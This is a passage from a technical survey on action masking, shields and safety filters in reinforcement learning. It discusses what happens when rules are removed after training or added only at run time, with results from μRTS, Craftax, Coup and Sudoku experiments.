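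An easier test is to log the total probability the policy gives to forbidden actions before applying the mask. The log is useful only if the policy has had a chance to learn what those actions do. In a policy trained under a mask, a high probability for a forbidden action may be left over from the random starting weights. A policy trained without the rule, or with a penalty or soft mask, gives a more meaningful log. The states where it conflicts with the rule most often are the ones to examine first.

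In a simulator, the developer can then directly measure how much the rule lowers the return. The program saves a state where the rule forbids an action the policy would otherwise choose, plays that action, and lets the policy continue. It repeats this many times, does the same for the best allowed action, and compares the average returns. Multiplying the difference by how often the state occurs gives Kujur's estimate of the damage. This test can underestimate the damage because a masked agent has not trained in the situations that follow a forbidden action.

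Turning the rule off in a small share of training episodes, say 5%, gives the agent that practice. For these episodes, the training code should store a mask that allows every action the environment can carry out, so that PPO compares probabilities correctly. The agent may still give the forbidden action almost no probability, in which case the code has to force that action occasionally in separate test games. Rules that protect people or equipment should stay on outside the simulator.

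With several agents, the effect of lifting a rule also depends on how many of them ignore it. If only one robot stops giving way at the doorway, it gets through sooner and the rule looks harmful, but if all the robots stop giving way, they crash. A developer should therefore lift the rule for one agent in some episodes and for the whole team in others, and judge a cooperative rule by the team's total reward.

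## What happens when the rule is taken away after training?

A developer may have to run an agent without the rule it trained under. For example, a simulator can compute exactly which actions are valid, but a physical robot may not have that information. The developer may also want to drop a heuristic rule once it has helped the agent through early training. In both cases, the agent's behaviour depends on what its network learned about the forbidden actions, and a network trained with a mask may have learned nothing about them.

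### Untrained logits

A masked action's logit gets no direct gradient, so it can stay close to its random starting value. In the earlier example, the snake faces down and has a logit of 2 for the fatal move "up". If training under the mask raises the logit for "left" from 1 to 4, the snake goes left 98% of the time with the mask on. With the mask off, it goes up 12% of the time and has a 29% chance of surviving ten such turns. Chung and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the mask on in live play.

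Once the snake goes left 98% of the time under the mask, raising the logit for left further hardly changes its behaviour, so training does little to widen the gap.

The problem grows with the number of masked actions. Suppose an agent in the strategy game μRTS has learned to give its worker's cell a logit 3 higher than every other cell's. With a mask that allows two units, it picks the worker 95% of the time. Without the mask, it picks the worker 57% of the time on the 4 × 4 map but only 3% of the time on the 24 × 24 map, where the softmax also includes 574 untrained logits.

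Huang and Ontañón tested this by running their masked agents without the mask:

| Map | Return with mask | Return without mask | Empty cells chosen per game, without mask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 × 4 | 40 | 33.5 | 64 |
| 10 × 10 | 40 | 25.9 | 129 |
| 16 × 16 | 40 | 17.3 | 165 |
| 24 × 24 | 40 | 17.4 | 150 |

Agents trained with a mask kept some of their skill when it was removed. On the largest map, they still picked a unit they could command in about 49 of 200 steps, whereas a random agent does so 0.7 times per game. Huang and Ontañón write that these agents did much better than agents trained with penalties. That holds on the three larger maps but not on the smallest, where agents trained with the best penalty did as well.

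An invalid choice in this game only wastes a step, so an agent can make 150 of them and still harvest, whereas a snake that made fatal choices as often would die almost at once.

Even this partial competence may not be reliable. *Exploring the Use of Invalid Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Liang and colleagues, 2023) used the same task and maps with twice as many training steps. Without the mask, its ordinary masked agents earned a little on the smallest map and nothing on the others. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Its agents also averaged only 34 with the mask on, so the two implementations probably differed.

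### Overrides can teach the wrong action

An agent can become even more dependent on an override used during training. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) recommends that algorithms such as PPO credit the action the policy proposed, even if the filter replaced it. This treats the filter as part of the environment and keeps PPO's probability ratios correct.

If the snake proposes "up" and the filter turns it left, towards food, the algorithm credits "up" with the food and raises its logit. A mask would have left that logit untrained, but the override trains it in the wrong direction. The paper warns that an agent may come to depend on the filter, but notes that this doesn't matter if the filter stays on.

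Penalizing each correction may not be enough to counter this effect. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), some agents lost 100 points whenever the shield blocked an action. The shielded agents earned more during training. But when the researchers ran each policy for 1,000 games without a shield after 270,000 training episodes, the agent that had trained without one did best, possibly because the shield blocks actions that could lead to a violation later, so the penalized agent rarely experiences the violation itself.

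### Teaching the network which actions are valid

Zabounidis and colleagues keep the mask during training but also teach the network to predict it. After the last hidden layer, they add one output per action to estimate the probability that the action is valid in the current state. They train these outputs to match the true mask. At run time, the system allows every action whose estimate is above 0.5.

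Some prediction errors matter more than others. Wrongly forbidding an action that the policy would never choose does no harm, but wrongly forbidding "descend" on a staircase can end the agent's progress. Zabounidis and colleagues therefore weight each action's error by

$$w_a(s) = \pi(a \mid s)\,\big|\log \pi^{\text{true}}(a \mid s) - \log \pi^{\text{pred}}(a \mid s)\big|$$

where $\pi^{\text{true}}$ and $\pi^{\text{pred}}$ are the policies under the true and predicted masks. They give forbidden actions a logit of −20 here instead of minus infinity, so that the logarithms stay finite. Wrongly forbidding an action with a probability of 0.9 then counts several hundred times as much as wrongly forbidding one with a probability of 0.001.

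The table shows average returns in the survival game Craftax for a single agent with three types of network.

| Training | Mask at test | Simple network | Recurrent network | Hybrid network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No mask | none | 26.9 | 36.7 | 43.9 |
| Mask only | true | 30.4 | 38.3 | 45.6 |
| Mask only | true mask removed | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Mask and predictor | true | 28.7 | 38.1 | 48.8 |
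| Mask and predictor | predicted | 28.6 | 36.4 | 43.2 |

Switching from true masks to predicted ones lowered the return of the agent with the predictor from 48.8 to 43.2, or about 11%. Zabounidis and colleagues report a 2% drop because they compare 43.2 with 43.9, the return of the agent trained without a mask. Their method roughly matches unmasked training in final return, while avoiding the suppression of valid actions that slows such training.

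The weighting was essential. With a standard loss that treats all actions equally, the hybrid network's return under predicted masks was only 21.2.

The agents trained with the mask alone performed very poorly. Their return of −0.9 in Craftax corresponds to losing nine points of health and achieving nothing. They also failed in a simpler version of the game, and in a corridor task from the game MiniHack their returns fell from about 1.0 to between 0.1 and 0.3. The Craftax figure may exaggerate the damage because the paper lists it among the results for predicted masks. If the test used an untrained predictor, that predictor would have forbidden actions arbitrarily.

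The trained predictor was right 99% of the time. If errors were independent across the 43 actions, about a third of its masks would contain a mistake. That may be acceptable for a legality rule, but it is risky for a safety rule. The agent also trained only under true masks, so it never encountered the situations that wrong predictions create.

In a multi-agent system, the predictor can use only what its own agent observes. If a central mask stops a robot at a blind corner because another robot is coming, the first robot can't learn to predict that mask from its own view, however long it trains.

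### Training the masked and unmasked policies together

Another approach is to make the policy itself avoid forbidden actions. Hou and colleagues consider the objective

$$J(\pi^m) - c\,\Phi(\pi)$$

where $J(\pi^m)$ is the masked policy's expected return and $\Phi(\pi)$ is the total probability that the unmasked policy gives to forbidden actions in the states it visits. They show that naive masking, which samples with the mask but computes gradients without it, follows this objective if $c$ is the advantage divided by the unmasked policy's total probability for allowed actions. They conclude that naive masking is a valid way to train both policies at once.

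This conclusion is too strong, because $c$ is negative whenever the advantage is negative. On average, naive masking makes forbidden actions less likely only while the value function underestimates returns. An untrained value function probably does so in this game, because rewards are never negative. In a game with many penalties, naive masking could make forbidden actions more likely on average.

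The off-policy method also samples with the mask, but PPO compares the new *unmasked* probability with the old *masked* one. This mismatch, described as a bug in an earlier section, is useful here because the large updates after good moves pull the unmasked policy towards the masked one. However, PPO may learn nothing from bad moves while the two policies are far apart.

Hou and colleagues tested naive masking and the off-policy method on the four μRTS maps, with four training runs each. Without the mask, agents trained by naive masking still earned a reward of about 30, and the off-policy agents did better. With the mask on, both averaged close to 40. Hou and colleagues recommend the off-policy method for most tasks and naive masking for harder ones, since naive masking did best on the largest map.

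A developer could also fix $c$ at a small positive value. The extra term would then always lower the probability of forbidden actions, and unlike a reward penalty, it wouldn't require the agent to try them. But it could bring back valid-action suppression.

### Changing a rule's weight after training

When a developer trains an agent with a penalty, the penalty becomes part of the agent's value estimates, and removing it normally means training again. Keane, Keyser and Kedziora (2025), in *Strategy Masking*, avoid this by learning a separate value for each part of the reward. The agent picks the action with the highest weighted sum

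$$\sum_k m_k\, Q^{(k)}(s,a)$$

and the developer can change the weights $m_k$ at any time. Despite its name, the method removes no actions. It works like a penalty whose size remains adjustable.

Suppose a snake estimates a value of 0.3 for moving next to a longer rival and 0.1 for staying away, and a separate output predicts one rule violation for the first move and none for the second. With a weight of −0.3 on violations, the totals are 0 and 0.1, so the snake stays away. With a weight of −0.1, the totals are 0.2 and 0.1, so it moves next to the rival.

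Keane and colleagues tested the method in Coup, a multiplayer card game in which players may claim to hold cards they don't have. The agent had separate values for winning, lying successfully, catching lies and provoking false accusations. During training, it valued only winning and played against a growing collection of earlier agents. The researchers then varied the weight on lying from −5 to 5 and ran 5,000 games at each setting.

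With a weight of 1, up to 70% of the agent's actions were lies, and its win rate fell steadily as the weight increased. With negative weights, lies fell to almost zero and the win rate barely changed, because winning rarely required lying in this setting. A rule against something the agent needs to win would lower its win rate more.

The separate values still depend on the agent's training policy, because they estimate what happens if the agent takes an action now and then follows that policy. After the weights change, the agent therefore chooses each action as if it would soon return to its old policy. The opponents didn't learn, so the experiment can't show whether learning opponents would exploit an agent that never lies. The method also works only with value-based algorithms, so it can't be applied directly to PPO.

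### Withdrawing a rule gradually

Gao and colleagues suggested, but did not test, removing Skynet's filter once the agents had learned basic skills, so that its bias would not limit their strategy.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) examines removing a shield, which blocks unsafe actions, from a single agent. If the developer switches the shield off suddenly, the agent retains some good behavior but has relied too much on the shield and must still learn which actions are unsafe. The paper instead proposes applying the shield with a probability that falls over time. The agent then occasionally takes a forbidden action, receives the negative reward and learns to avoid that action before the shield is gone.

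Training partly without a rule doesn't always prepare agents for its removal. Meisheri and colleagues' Pommerman agents trained without the filter in 70% of their games but still lost far more often without it than with it.

Multi-agent evidence comes mainly from studies of restrictions meant to simplify exploration. *Growing Action Spaces* (Farquhar, Gustafson and colleagues, 2019) starts with a small set of actions and enlarges it during training. Its method learns values for several action sets at once, so experience and estimates from the small set carry over to the full one. This is possible because a good restricted policy remains available when the restriction is lifted. Farquhar and colleagues report that the method works in StarCraft battles with many units. In Cao and colleagues' study, drones that chose from a growing share of road junctions ended up with a better policy than drones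 under a fixed mask.

Both results support relaxing a heuristic rule during training. They provide little evidence about safety rules, where each mistake can end the game.

With several agents, removing one agent's rule also changes what the others should do. Suppose a mask always made robot B wait at the doorway, so robot A learned to drive straight through. Passing earns a reward of 1, and a crash gives each robot −9. A going while B waits is an equilibrium even without the mask, so this behavior could survive the mask's removal. But the mask kept B's logit for "go" from being trained. If B now goes a quarter of the time, A's average reward for driving through is 0.75 − 2.25 = −1.5, and A should learn to wait.

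Suppose the developer withdraws the mask gradually, first lifting it on only 20% of steps. B then goes 5% of the time, and driving through still earns A an average of 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5. A therefore keeps going while B learns from the crashes to wait, and the developer can lift the mask more often as B improves.

### Adding a rule only at run time

The opposite mismatch occurs when an agent trains without a rule and a filter enforces it later. The filter changes the agent's actions, which changes the states it reaches. If the filter overrides the agent on 2% of steps, 64% of 50-step games include at least one override, and the rest of the game may differ from what the agent practised.

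*Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) studies this problem in robots that learn from human demonstrations rather than by reinforcement learning. A robot can perform well in the states its demonstrations cover but fail in those the filter sends it to. The paper proposes collecting more varied demonstrations so that the robot learns several ways to finish a task. This doesn't require predicting exactly where the filter will send the robot.

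With reinforcement learning, the developer can train with the filter on. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) does this for a competitive robot game and calls it critical to use the same filter in training and deployment. The robots experience the consequences of each correction, so they learn tactics that rarely trigger one. In a team, the other agents also get practice with a partner that the filter sometimes stops.

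A filter added at run time can nevertheless help when the original policy makes serious mistakes, as it did in Pommerman. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found the same in simulated diabetes treatment. Policies that kept to safety limits in training often broke them on new patients. For strong algorithms, adding a shield at test time increased the time patients' blood sugar stayed in the target range by 13–14%. These policies were already operating outside their training conditions, so preventing bad actions probably mattered more than avoiding a further mismatch with training.

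### When the mask is costly or unknown

Sometimes the developer knows the rule but can't tell when it applies. In Sudoku, a player may not repeat a number in a row or column, but an agent given only a picture of handwritten digits has to recognize them before it can apply the rule. Han, Dastani and Wang (2026), in *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train a network to translate the picture into digits.

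The developer supplies the conditions for each action and the general constraints, such as the rule that a cell can't contain two numbers. The network turns the picture into probabilities for complete descriptions of the board, and a logical circuit gives impossible descriptions a probability of zero. The system takes the most likely description and masks the actions whose conditions don't hold in it. It learns from labels that record only whether a step broke a constraint, so nobody has to label the digits.

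Han and colleagues tested a single agent on 16 puzzle tasks. The table gives the final reward for the largest puzzles of three kinds and, in brackets, the share of training episodes that contained a violation.

| Task | PPO | Learned soft mask | Han and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sudoku, 5 × 5 | −5.2 (100%) | −3.3 (18.3%) | 2.7 (4.3%) |
| Ten queens on a chessboard | −0.6 (100%) | −1.6 (98.2%) | 1.0 (1.5%) |
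| Sudoku from pictures, 5 × 5 | −2.2 (100%) | −1.4 (53.7%) | 0.8 (2.5%) |

Much of PPO's disadvantage comes from not knowing the actions' conditions. The logical structure also helps the agent generalize. After training on a single forbidden move, the system lowered the probability of four related moves, while a method that only penalized violations lowered the probability of only that one move.

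The system still breaks rules while it learns to read the board, so it isn't suitable for training in settings where one violation could hurt someone. It also assumes that the developer's constraints are correct.

In other cases, the developer can check an action but doesn't have time to check them all, as when testing a building design takes a long simulation. Reboul and colleagues study how a single agent should choose which actions to test. In their model, validity depends on known features, so testing one action can show whether many others are valid.

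An agent can lose reward unnecessarily if it assumes that every untested action is valid and follows the best plan on that assumption. Suppose an untested action might open a shortcut at the start of an episode, and a failed attempt ends the episode with no reward. If an action with the same features is available at the end of a slower route known to be valid, the agent can collect nearly all the reward first and test the action there. It then loses very little reward if the action fails, and the result also applies to the shortcut.

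Reboul and colleagues' planning method looks for tests that lose little reward, weighing that loss against the chance of reaching an untested action. They also tested it on 1,000 small random problems where the agent started with a similar mask from an earlier task. Having that mask greatly reduced the reward lost to exploration, and the planning method generally lost less than the optimistic one. The theory requires exact scores and features that determine whether an action is valid, so it suits a reliable simulator better than noisy trials with physical robots.
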